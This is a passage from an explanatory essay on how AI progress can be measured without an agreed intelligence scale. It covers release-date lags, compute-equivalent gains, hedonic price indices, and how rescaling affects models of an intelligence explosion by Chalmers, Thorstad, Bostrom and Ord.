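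Other work in this line uses scores that aren't real numbers, or no scores at all. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) assigns ordinal numbers to idealised agents according to which of those numbers they can recognise. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) determines only which of two agents is more intelligent, and connects this comparison to the theory of elections, in which many voters' preferences have to produce one result. Neither paper gives a usable measure of how much more intelligent one agent is than another. The order of addition matters for infinite ordinals (1 + ω equals ω, but ω + 1 is larger), so we can't average such scores or calculate a growth rate from them in the usual way.

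## Measuring in months, compute or money instead

Researchers can describe some gaps between AI systems using only the agreed ranking, by measuring them in something other than intelligence. If a new model matches one released four months earlier, it is four months behind on every scale that keeps the ranking. Researchers also measure gaps in training compute (the number of operations used to train a system) and in money.

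### Lags

An *open-weight* model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the ECI. Its earlier estimate was three months, or about 7 points.

The months and the points are different kinds of claim. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates a model's lag as

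lag = D − T

where D is the model's release date and T is the earliest date on which a closed model had at least the same score. A monotone transformation never changes which scores are at least as high as others, so it can't change T. On a chart, relabelling the vertical axis moves the points up or down but never sideways.

The table shows this for four systems in Epoch AI's figures. The last column is an exponential version of the index, which doubles with each five-point rise in the original and has GPT-5 set to 100.

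| System | Weights | Released | ECI | Exponential version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | closed | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | closed | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 161 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | closed | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 292 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 20 April 2026 | 151.6 | 125 |

On both scales, Gemini 3 Pro is the first closed system in the table to score at least as high as Kimi K2.6, so Kimi lags the closed systems by 153 days, or five months. The gaps in score do depend on the scale. GPT-5.4 Pro's lead over Kimi is about four times Kimi's lead over GPT-5 on the ECI, but nearly seven times on the exponential version.

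The difference between a gap in score and a lag in time matters when people ask whether open models are falling further behind. Suppose open and closed models both gain 15 points a year on the ECI, with open models 8 points behind. The gap stays constant on the ECI and doubles every four months on the exponential version, but the lag in months is constant on both.

A lag has this advantage only if we read it from the release dates. If we instead divide the 8-point gap by the ECI's growth of 14 points a year, we get nearly seven months, not four. The division assumes that the best scores rise at a constant rate, but they rise in uneven steps. Ho and colleagues similarly conclude that several laboratories were probably only months apart, because the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another when the best scores were rising by 0.55 units a year.

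Any weakness in the ranking also affects the lags. If Kimi's score were two points lower, its closest match in the table would be GPT-5 and its lag would be more than eight months. A two-point change is well within Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi (148.4 to 159.3). The lag depends on the test too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, it warns that some companies that host open models may run them badly, making the models look worse on private tests.

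### Compute-equivalent gains

A *compute-equivalent gain* is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the new method. Suppose an old method scores 50 with 10²⁴ operations and 60 with 3 × 10²⁴. If a new method scores 60 with 10²⁴, its gain is threefold. Relabelling the scores would turn both 60s into the same new number, so the gain would still be threefold.

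Researchers seldom have two systems with exactly the same score. Suppose they trained the old method at only two levels of compute, and it scored 50 with 10²⁴ operations and 70 with 10²⁵. If the new method scores 60 with 10²⁴, the ranking shows only that the gain is between one and ten. To get a single figure, they have to draw a curve between the two old scores. A straight line against the logarithm of compute gives a gain of 3.2. If they first convert the scores to a scale that doubles every five points, the same procedure gives 1.6. Training the old method at more levels of compute would narrow the range on every scale.

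The gain from a method can also depend on how much compute is used in the training runs being compared. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* estimates that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, is worth 10 to 50 times the compute at large scale, and says that some methods help much less in small training runs. A claim that a method is worth ten times the compute is therefore incomplete without the size of the training run, but it doesn't require a scale of intelligence.

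Estimates of *algorithmic efficiency* make the same comparison across years by measuring how quickly the compute needed to reach a fixed level falls. A 2024 paper by Ho and others estimated that it fell by a factor of about 3 a year from 2012 to 2023. The later estimate by Ho and colleagues, which uses the capability scores behind the ECI, is a factor of about 6 a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives a factor of 16 to 60 a year for 2023 to 2025.

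These estimates differ partly because they count different things. The lowest covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. MIRI's includes later stages and measures how fast newer models reach levels that others have already reached. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thinks it is too high, because developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks and test questions may leak into the training data. Many of the newer models are also reasoning models, so some of their compute may have moved from training to use. These are good objections to the ranking at equal compute, and a better capability scale wouldn't resolve them.

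Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more. It warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates nearly tenfold. It also warns that much of the progress may come from better data instead of better algorithms.

### When the scale comes back

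One of those assumptions can make the scale matter again. A common way to estimate efficiency is to fit a formula such as

score = a + b · log₁₀(compute) + c · year

and divide c by b. If the score rises by 15 points a year at fixed compute, and by 20 points for each tenfold increase in compute, then a year is worth 0.75 of a tenfold increase, or 5.6 times. As with a sharp bend in a trend, this ratio is the same on every smooth scale if both slopes come from the same level of capability.

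The ratio depends on the scale if the slopes come from different levels. Suppose the gain per year comes from systems near 150 points and the gain per tenfold of compute comes from systems near 140. The estimate becomes 32 times a year on a scale where a point's value doubles every ten points, and 2.4 times a year on one where it halves. Comparing only systems with nearly equal scores avoids this problem but leaves much less data.

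The rate at one level also needn't hold at another. The same discussion of MIRI's estimate gives rates at three levels, which work out to about 17, 26 and 17 times a year. Each rate can be right on every scale, but we can't use any of them to predict what will happen at a level no system has reached.

Extrapolating a trend in capability has the same difficulty. Ho and colleagues extended their straight line by three years, to October 2028, and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks. Their conversion formula implies that the last 0.55 units of progress before GPT-5 raised the horizon from about 24 minutes to three hours. Adding that many minutes each year would have produced a forecast of only 11 hours for 2028. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 passed that in February 2026, so the forecast based on minutes was worse. Forecasters learned this from later results rather than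 from the ranking they had in 2025.

### The price of a fixed level

The cost of using a system allows similar comparisons. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching various scores on six benchmarks fell. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year, and the prices of reaching other milestones fell by factors of 9 to 900 a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year for advanced models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

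Relabelling the scores changes none of these figures, because each compares prices at one level. But to measure how fast the price of AI has fallen overall, an economist has to combine systems at many levels.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, builds an index that does this. The simplest approach, a *matched-model* index, follows each model's own price from month to month. It misses most of the improvement, because a better model usually arrives at about the price of the one it surpasses, and the older model's price hardly moves. Zhu therefore also uses a *hedonic* index, a method economists developed for products whose quality changes quickly, such as computers. It fits the formula

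log p = α + βθ + δ

where p is a model's posted price, θ is its capability and β shows how much more buyers are charged for higher capability. The remaining term, δ, has a separate value for each month. If δ falls, a model of the same capability has become cheaper.

Zhu estimated θ from 4,605 benchmark scores, using a statistical model much like the ECI's, and combined the estimates with 21,024 posted prices. He fitted the formula to 13 months of data at a time, kept only the change between the last two months, then moved forward a month and repeated.

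The zero and unit of θ don't matter, since adding a constant to every capability changes only α, and doubling every capability halves β. But a non-linear relabelling does. Suppose that in January, system X costs $1 and the more capable system Y costs $2. In July the only system on sale is Z, which is more capable than either and costs $2. The index compares that $2 with what Z's capability would have cost in January, which we find by extending the line through X and Y.

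| Capability scale | X | Y | Z | January price for Z's capability | Fall by July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 1 | 2 | 3 | $4 | 50% |
| 10θ + 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 | $4 | 50% |
| 2 to the power θ | 2 | 4 | 8 | $8 | 75% |
| log₂ θ | 0 | 1 | 1.58 | $3 | 33% |

All four scales rank the systems in the same order, but only the first two give the same fall in price. If Z had been exactly as capable as Y and cost $1, the fall would have been 50% in every row.

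From January 2025 to July 2026, Zhu's main index fell by 0.51 a year in natural logarithms, or about 40% a year. The matched-model index fell by only 7% a year. The average posted price rose slightly, so the entire fall in the main index came from the models on sale becoming more capable. Half of that fall came in February and September 2025, and the index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

Zhu then tested how much the result depended on the capability scale. Ten benchmarks, which he calls anchors, link older models to newer ones. Six of them behaved differently for models released in different years, possibly because some models' training data included the questions. He removed those six and estimated every capability again. The new ranking was almost identical to the old one, with a correlation of 0.998, but the price index fell more slowly.

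| Treatment of errors in capability | Yearly fall with all ten anchors | Without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from the range of plausible capabilities (Zhu's main method) | 40% | 29% |
| Pull uncertain estimates towards those of models from the same month | 53% | 30% |
| Treat the estimates as exact | 59% | 32% |

Removing the anchors hardly changed the rise in average capability, measured in standard deviations, but in the last two rows it roughly halved the price difference associated with each standard deviation. Zhu concludes that agreement on rankings "does not license claims about levels or increments". His main method supports this less strongly than the other two, because the change in its first row is small enough to be chance. But the other rows changed a lot while the ranking hardly changed, which shows that the spacing problem can alter an economic statistic governments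 might want to use.

The price of completing a task depends on how many tokens a model writes as well as the price per token, and some models write many more tokens than others. Zhu also estimated the price per completed task, but the results are compatible with either a large fall or a large rise. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had counted each model's tokens only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to earlier months. He withdrew the per-task result from the first version of the paper. He notes that Epoch AI researchers tracked the cheapest way to reach each level of performance and found that its cost had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, but his data cover too few of the models in that study to test this.

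### What people gain from AI

In *General capability*, Lewis argues that economic measures are perhaps the least bad summary of AI progress. The amount people will pay for an upgrade shows how much they value it, though it may not show how much more capable it is. He points out that a doubling of unemployment would clearly matter, while it is unclear whether anyone should care if the ECI reaches 300. Most accounts of AI transforming the world also include large economic effects, so the absence of those effects would be evidence against such a transformation.

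A company deciding whether to buy an AI system needs to know what it costs and what work it does, which is a strong argument for measuring in money instead of intelligence. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that the leading systems complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what human labour would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have become longer. At that rate, a system would do a $1,000 job for about $30, when it succeeds. Comparing those two amounts doesn't require a scale of intelligence.

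Researchers can also measure how much faster people work with AI. If a job takes ten hours without it and eight with it, the worker is 1.25 times as fast. But Lewis notes that METR's studies of programmers found effects ranging from a 20% slowdown to a 20% speed-up while time horizons grew from about one hour to about five. Some programmers have told him that they no longer write code by hand, yet he sees no corresponding break in the time-horizon chart. He suggests several explanations, including that programmers took some of the early benefit as more pleasant work instead of more output.

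Tests on real jobs can also conflict with capability scores. In November, Epoch AI tried six models on its own work. None of them, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard it expects of an employee. An employer can use that result even without a number for how far the models fell short.

But economic measures depend on much besides capability. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* attributes falling prices to competition as well as efficiency. If a company halves its price to avoid losing customers to an equally good rival, its revenue also halves, though its system is as capable as before. Zhu's index uses posted prices, so it misses private discounts, and he warns that subsidies may keep prices far from costs. Revenue can also rise because businesses have learned to use a system they bought a year earlier.

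Output can grow without any gain in capability. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Companies could use that capacity to run several times as many copies of the same model and complete far more work, although no copy would be more intelligent. The growth models in the next section often track the efficiency of AI software because more efficient software lets the same computers do more research.

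Competition can also make revenue exaggerate small differences in capability. Lewis compares AI with football, where the best players may earn many times as much as ordinary professionals but don't run ten times as fast. If most customers choose the best available system, a company whose system is only slightly better could take most of the market.

### Equal months, equal tenfolds, equal dollars

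Treating each month, unit of compute or dollar as an equal step in intelligence brings back the original problem. If a laboratory releases three systems at equal intervals, each better than the last, the equal intervals don't show that the two improvements in intelligence were equal.

| Measure | First system | Second | Third | Second step compared with the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | January 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 | half as large |
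| Training compute (operations) | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | twice as large, counting tenfolds |
| Monthly price customers will pay | $20 | $40 | $200 | eight times as large |

Each row is correct about its own quantity, but none shows whether the second improvement in intelligence was larger than the first. Counting operations instead of tenfold increases would make the second step in compute 110 times as large as the first. The change in price can also be described in two ways, as rising by $20 and then $160, or as doubling and then increasing fivefold.

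Measuring intelligence in months also makes it impossible to test how fast intelligence grows. If we define one step as the progress made in a month, AI advances exactly one step every month, whether laboratories make a breakthrough or hardly improve their systems.

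## Models of an intelligence explosion

We can compare AI systems by months, computing power or money without a scale of intelligence. Doing without a scale is harder in an *intelligence explosion*, where intelligence drives the progress. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, arguing that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every human at such activities could design better machines than we can, and those machines could design better ones in turn.

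A ranking is enough to describe Good's series of ever better machines, but it doesn't show that the machines improve much or quickly. Each machine could be so little better than the last that the whole series stays near the human level, or each could take a century to build.

### When each machine is 10% better

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) uses a *proportionality thesis*, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose humans score 100 and build a machine that scores 110. The machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, so it can design one that scores at least 10% higher than theirs, or at least 121. If this continues, the 49th machine scores over 10,000.

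"Proportionate" has meaning only on a ratio scale. If we take the base-10 logarithm of these scores, humans score 2 and the first three machines score 2.041, 2.083 and 2.124. The first machine now scores 2.07% higher than its human designers, but the second machine, which the first designed, scores only 2.03% higher than the first. The thesis is false on this scale, although the machines are the same.

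Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument for an intelligence explosion succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, "perhaps a logarithmic measure". He therefore considers only measures that agree well enough with our intuitions. This helps little, because people have conflicting intuitions about how far apart levels of intelligence are, as the disputes over chess ratings and time horizons show.

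His conclusion depends less on the choice of scale than his premise does. On the logarithmic scale, each machine scores 0.041 higher than the last, so the series still passes every level. If the improvements instead shrink from 10% to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the series never gets more than about 21% above the human level. If better machines than that are possible, the series stays below them on every scale that preserves the ranking. Whether the series stays below some possible machine therefore depends only on the ranking, while the number of generations needed to become "a hundred times" as intelligent depends on the scale.

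Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another that we care about, such as scientific reasoning. The first must satisfy the proportionality thesis, but the link between the two can be much looser. For any level of scientific reasoning, there only has to be some level of programming ability high enough to guarantee it. This condition doesn't require proportions, and it remains true if we take the logarithm of either ability.

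### Linear gains from exponential hardware

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) replies that growth in intelligence is likely to slow. One of his five reasons is that exponential growth in computing power has produced "at best" linear growth in performance. For this he relies on *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022), which compared computing power with results in five fields.

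| Field | Measure of performance | Gain for each tenfold increase in computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points |
| Protein folding | similarity to the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points |
| Oil exploration (BP) | share of offshore exploratory wells that succeed | 43 percentage points |
| Weather forecasting | error in temperature three days ahead | one third of a degree Fahrenheit |

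The evidence is uneven. The chess figure comes from 31 programs, and the protein-folding figure from only five. But even if every figure is right, whether the word "linear" applies depends on the measures in the second column.

Because Elo is a logarithmic scale, a gain of 242 points multiplies a program's odds against a fixed opponent by four. If computing power grows exponentially, so do the odds. Thorstad asks his opponents for measures that show consistent exponential growth and says nobody has supplied a plausible one. Bradley–Terry strength is such a measure, and it is as plausible as Elo because it describes the same games. METR's time horizon, published a year after his paper, is another.

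The other three measures have a fixed limit, as accuracy does in image recognition, so none of them could improve exponentially for long even if the underlying methods did. Three-day forecasts had an average error of 3.0 degrees in 2017. If each further tenfold increase in computing power removed a third of a degree, the error would reach zero after nine such increases. If accuracy were measured by the reciprocal of the error, it would rise faster and faster to infinity.

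Thompson and colleagues also estimated exponents like those economists use, which give the percentage rise in output for each 1% rise in an input. They obtained 0.05 for computing power in chess, far below the 0.25 to 0.4 others have estimated for physical capital's effect on national output. But they treated the Elo rating itself as the output, and Elo has no true zero. For a program rated 2000, a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power corresponds to an exponent of about 0.053. If chess officials had started their scale 2,000 points higher, the exponent for the same program would be 0.026. With strength as the output, the exponent is about 0.6, above the range for physical capital.

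Thorstad has a second argument for slow growth. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, so if intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. He finds this implausible, as many readers will. But if each doubling counts as one step, the same growth makes computers only 25 steps more intelligent, which doesn't sound absurd. Still, he is right to ask anyone who uses the larger number to explain what follows from it, because a 33-million-fold increase in a measure of intelligence doesn't show that machines have become 33 million times better at designing machines.

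### Two halves of one equation

Changing the intelligence scale can't make AI research faster. But we can reach wrong conclusions if we measure the pace of progress on one scale and the benefit to research on another.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's model of an explosion, which Thorstad criticises, shows how this can happen. Bostrom divides the effort that goes into improving AI by its *recalcitrance*, the effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. He supposes that human effort alone doubles AI's intelligence every 18 months, and that AI systems then add effort of their own in proportion to their intelligence. If I is intelligence, t is time in months and both kinds of effort are equal when I is 1, then

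dI/dt = (ln 2 / 18) · I · (1 + I)

The 1 in the brackets is the human effort and the I is the AI effort. The equation gives the figures Thorstad quotes for the model, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold just before month 18 and becomes infinite at month 18.

*Summary*, a post about Thorstad's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains his reply. Intelligence can't have doubled every 18 months, he says, because it grows more slowly than the hardware. Suppose we accept this and measure intelligence by B = log₂ I, which rises by one unit every 18 months under human effort alone. Bostrom's equation becomes

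dB/dt = (1 + 2^B) / 18

Recalcitrance fell as the value of I rose, but it is now constant. B still becomes infinite at month 18, because each one-unit increase in B doubles the AI systems' research effort.

To avoid that result, Thorstad needs to claim instead that research effort rises only in proportion to B. If we start B at 1 instead of 0, the equation becomes dB/dt = (1 + B)/18, and B grows exponentially without ever becoming infinite. A rise of ten units in B, which corresponds to a thousandfold rise in I, then takes about 32 months, compared with almost 18 months in Bostrom's model and 15 years if AI doesn't help at all.

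These two models differ in what they predict will happen, not just in how they label it. In one, each equal step in B doubles the research that AI systems do, and in the other it adds a fixed amount. Researchers could test these predictions by measuring how much research successive systems do, without first agreeing on a scale of intelligence. The results from chess and weather forecasting don't show which model is right, because they show how computing power affects performance, not how performance affects AI research.

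### The rest of Thorstad's case

Some of Thorstad's other reasons don't depend on a scale of intelligence. One is about how long a process takes. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of it without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Physical limits also apply whichever scale is used. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them onto a chip makes it harder to power and cool.

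His argument that good ideas become harder to find depends partly on how we count ideas. The number of drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. This measure counts all drugs equally, although some matter more than others. He also cites an eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research between 1971 and 2014, a figure that counts each doubling of the number of transistors as the same amount of output. If we count transistors instead, and their number doubled every two years, the number added each year grew about three-million-fold while research effort grew eighteenfold, so productivity rose more than 160,000-fold.

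Thorstad also rightly criticizes the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers argues that a relatively small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Calling these differences "small" and "large" already assumes a spacing, and Thorstad doubts that the first was small. He also objects that a single case from the early years of computing can't show that high returns will last through many generations of machines, and this objection holds on every scale.

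### What relabelling does to the exponent

Many models of AI that improves AI use the equation

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is the level of the best system and k is a constant. The exponent r describes the returns to a higher level. If r is 1, a system at twice the level makes progress twice as fast, and growth is exponential. If r is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is greater than 1, growth is *singular*, which means that A passes every finite level before some finite date.

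Suppose another researcher measures the same systems by B = A^p, where p is positive. By the chain rule,

dB/dt = pA^(p − 1) · dA/dt = pk · A^(r + p − 1)

Replacing A with B^(1/p) gives

dB/dt = pk · B^(1 + (r − 1)/p)

The exponent has changed from r to 1 + (r − 1)/p. Because p is positive, (r − 1)/p has the same sign as r − 1, so the new exponent is on the same side of 1 as r.

| Exponent on A | On the square root of A | On A squared | On A to the power 10 |
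|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 1.05 |

In the first row, better systems speed up progress measured by A but have no effect on progress measured by the square root of A. We therefore learn little from a published exponent of 0.5 or 0.95 unless we know what A measures. But none of these changes of scale can turn a model that never reaches infinity into one that does.

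The date of the singularity also stays the same. If A starts at A₀, it becomes infinite at

t* = A₀^(1 − r) / (k(r − 1))

With A₀ = 1, k = 0.5 per year and r = 1.5, the formula gives four years. If we use A² as the measure instead of A, k becomes 1 per year and r becomes 1.25, and the formula still gives four years.

Taking the logarithm of A, unlike raising A to a power, changes an exponent of 1 to 0, because it turns exponential growth into linear growth. If r is greater than 1 and B is the natural logarithm of A, the equation becomes dB/dt = k · e^((r − 1)B), and B becomes infinite on the same date as A.

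### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

If dA/dt is a simple power of A, any growth faster than exponential makes A infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that this isn't true of every formula. For example, if dA/dt = A log A, A grows faster than any exponential but is finite on every date. He suggests that such an equation might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another.

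The opening example gave four yearly releases "explosive" scores of 2, 4, 16 and 256, which grow this way. The table adds a fifth release.

| Year | A | log₂ A | log₂ of log₂ A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 256 | 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 16 | 4 |
| Shape | faster than exponential | exponential | linear |

Whether growth is faster than exponential therefore depends on the scale. Singular growth, which passes every finite level before a fixed date, is still singular on a logarithmic scale. Suppose A = 10/(10 − t), with t in years. A reaches 10 after 9 years, 100 after 9.9 years and 1,000 after 9.99 years. Its logarithm (base 10) reaches 1, 2 and 3 at those times, and both A and its logarithm pass every finite level before year 10.

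We can see why by adding up the time that growth takes. If dA/dt = f(A), a small gain dA takes dA/f(A) of time. Growth is singular if the total for all the gains up to infinity is finite:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

On another scale B, where dB/dt = g(B), the same gain takes time dB/g(B). This equals the time calculated on scale A because both are the length of the same period, so the total times are also equal, as long as B becomes infinite when A does. Ord calls two measures *similar* if each grows without bound whenever the other does. If growth is singular on one measure, it is singular on every similar measure.

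A rising growth rate is therefore not enough to show that a measure will reach infinity by some finite date. Ord gives the example of a measure, A, that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If the pattern continued, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and its logarithm would grow as the square of time. This is faster than exponential growth, but A would still be finite on every date.

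### A singularity made by the scale

The result fails when one measure has an upper limit and the other doesn't. Suppose an AI system's reliability on some kind of task rises by two percentage points a year.

| Year | Tasks completed correctly | Mean number of tasks per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | infinite |

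The last column, A, is 1 divided by the failure rate. If reliability rises steadily between the yearly figures, A satisfies dA/dt = 0.02A², so its exponent is 2 and its growth is singular. A researcher who had only this column might conclude that each improvement was making the next one easier. In the middle column, the exponent is 0 and growth is steady until year 5, when the system stops making mistakes.

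Ord calls this a *coordinate singularity*, a physics term for an infinity that comes from how we measure something. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the edge, and physicists took decades to establish that better coordinates removed it. The infinity at the centre is an *essential singularity*, which no change of coordinates removes.

The analogy is useful but less exact than it seems. We can turn any singular growth in A into a finite curve by plotting A/(1 + A), which reaches 1 on the date when A becomes infinite. We therefore can't tell whether a singularity is essential by checking whether some relabelling removes it. A better test is whether a more intelligent system would still be possible after that date. In the example it would, because a system that never fails at simple tasks may be useless at harder ones.

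Ord warns that METR's time horizon could become infinite in the same way. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like METR's, whatever their length. It might still be unable to keep learning, to learn from few examples or to think creatively, and other systems might solve harder problems with less computing power. The horizon can become infinite in forecasts where each doubling takes less time than the last, even while the ECI rises at a constant rate.

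He adds that an infinite horizon wouldn't necessarily set off an explosion, because the horizon measures the length of the tasks the system can complete, not how fast it works.

### The time between generations

The equations above treat progress as continuous, but AI systems improve in steps. A laboratory has to design, train and test a system before the system can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one round the *generation time*.

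If every round takes the same time and adds a finite amount, growth can't be singular, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date. Under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity by a finite date. If each round instead adds A² to A, the levels are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and so on, which grow faster than exponentially but are always finite.

Growth is singular only if the level eventually passes every bound and the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ord calls the second condition the *Zeno condition*, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps. The table shows four cases in which the first round takes a year.

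| Length of the rounds | Time for 10 rounds | Time for 1,000 rounds | Time for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one year | 10 years | 1,000 years | no finite time |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on | 2.9 years | 7.5 years | no finite time |
| Each 10% shorter than the last | 6.5 years | 10 years | 10 years |
| Each half as long as the last | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |

The size of the improvements hardly affects whether growth is singular. In the second row, growth isn't singular even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. In the third row, it is singular even if the rounds add only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, because those amounts add up to infinity.

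Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described the case in the last row in 1985, with a first round of two years. If computers double in speed every two years and AI systems running on them take over the work, those systems work twice as fast after the first doubling. The second doubling then takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers adds that each machine might also be 10% more intelligent than the last, in which case intelligence would become infinite within four years. If the rounds stayed at two years, raising intelligence a hundredfold would take 49 rounds, or 98 years. The shortening of the rounds therefore produces the singularity, even on the logarithmic scale.

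Using generation time, the time taken to produce each new system, makes the argument much less dependent on a scale of intelligence, because people who disagree about how far apart the systems are can still agree on how long each one took. Doubling times depend on the scale. If a laboratory takes six months over every system and the scores are 2, 4, 16 and 256, the score doubles once in the first round, twice in the second and four times in the third. The average doubling time falls from six months to three and then to one and a half, and it would keep falling towards zero if the pattern continued. But the generation time stays at six months, so growth isn't singular.

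The remaining assumption about the scale is that every system has a finite score. In the reliability example, a laboratory that releases one system a year can go from 50 tasks per failure to infinity in one round, if the next system never fails. A minimum generation time therefore rules out singular growth only on scales where every system a laboratory can build has a finite score.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and improving the main stage of training takes months. An AI system can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly unless the model itself improves. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks also applies: if a generation takes ten months and AI can speed up only nine tenths of the work, no generation will take less than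 one month.

If each round multiplies A by the same factor, Ord expects A to grow exponentially at first, at the speed of human research, then faster than exponentially as AI shortens the rounds. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off. On a logarithmic scale, the curve starts as a straight line, bends upward, becomes a steeper straight line and then flattens. Ord suggests that governments consider requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times.

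### Counting researchers instead of measuring intelligence

Economists have found another way to avoid the problem. In a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, which Ord describes, AI systems can already do research as well as a person. A is their computational efficiency, so it doubles if better software lets the same computers run twice as many of these AI researchers. This puts A on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so the exponent r has a definite value.

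The model builds on the economist Charles Jones's equation for the growth of technology:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1 − β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and it is lower if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is higher if new ideas become harder to find more quickly. If all the researchers are AI systems, L equals the computing power C multiplied by the efficiency A, and the equation becomes

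dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1 + λ − β)

With C fixed, growth is singular if λ is greater than β. Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, so that r is 1.2. After each doubling of efficiency, completing the next one in the same time would require 64% more researchers. The doubling has supplied 100% more, so the next one takes 13% less time. If the first doubling takes a year, efficiency becomes infinite after 7.7 years. If λ is instead 0.5 and β is 0.7, completing the next doubling in the same time would require 164% more researchers, but only 100% more are available, so each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

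Progress can accelerate even as good ideas become harder to find. A commenter on *Summary* makes this point against Thorstad and argues that the strongest case for an explosion concerns the price of research labour, not intelligence. If the price falls fast enough, the world could have "orders of magnitude more effective intellectual labour from AI than from humans", however we measure intelligence.

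Counting equally good researchers is a better foundation than the proportionality thesis, because it is easier than measuring how much better one researcher is than another. But the result is an explosion of labour, in which no AI system ever becomes more intelligent than the first. A thousand average researchers may miss what a brilliant one would see, just as a thousand average chess players who pool their ideas won't necessarily beat a grandmaster.

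Ord regards such models as something of a lower bound on what might happen, since AI systems could also work on raising their intelligence. But he notes that even unlimited efficiency might not make a system better than humans at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off on other tasks.

### Finite data and ceilings

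Past data cannot prove that growth is singular, because the condition for a singularity involves every level up to infinity and researchers can observe only the levels that AI systems have reached. If dA/dt equals A² up to a level of 1,000 and 1,000A above it, growth looks singular until A reaches 1,000 and then becomes exponential. An exponent above 1 over some range is evidence for singular growth, but the exponent may change at higher levels.

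Measurement errors make this worse. The table shows three models in which the first doubling would take a year if progress on A continued exponentially at its starting rate.

| Exponent r | Time to grow a thousandfold | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 11.9 years | never |
| 1 | 10 years | never |
| 1.05 | 8.4 years | 29 years |

Even after a thousandfold increase, exponential and singular growth are only a year and a half apart. Benchmark scores and time horizons are far too noisy to distinguish these exponents reliably, even if everyone accepts the scale.

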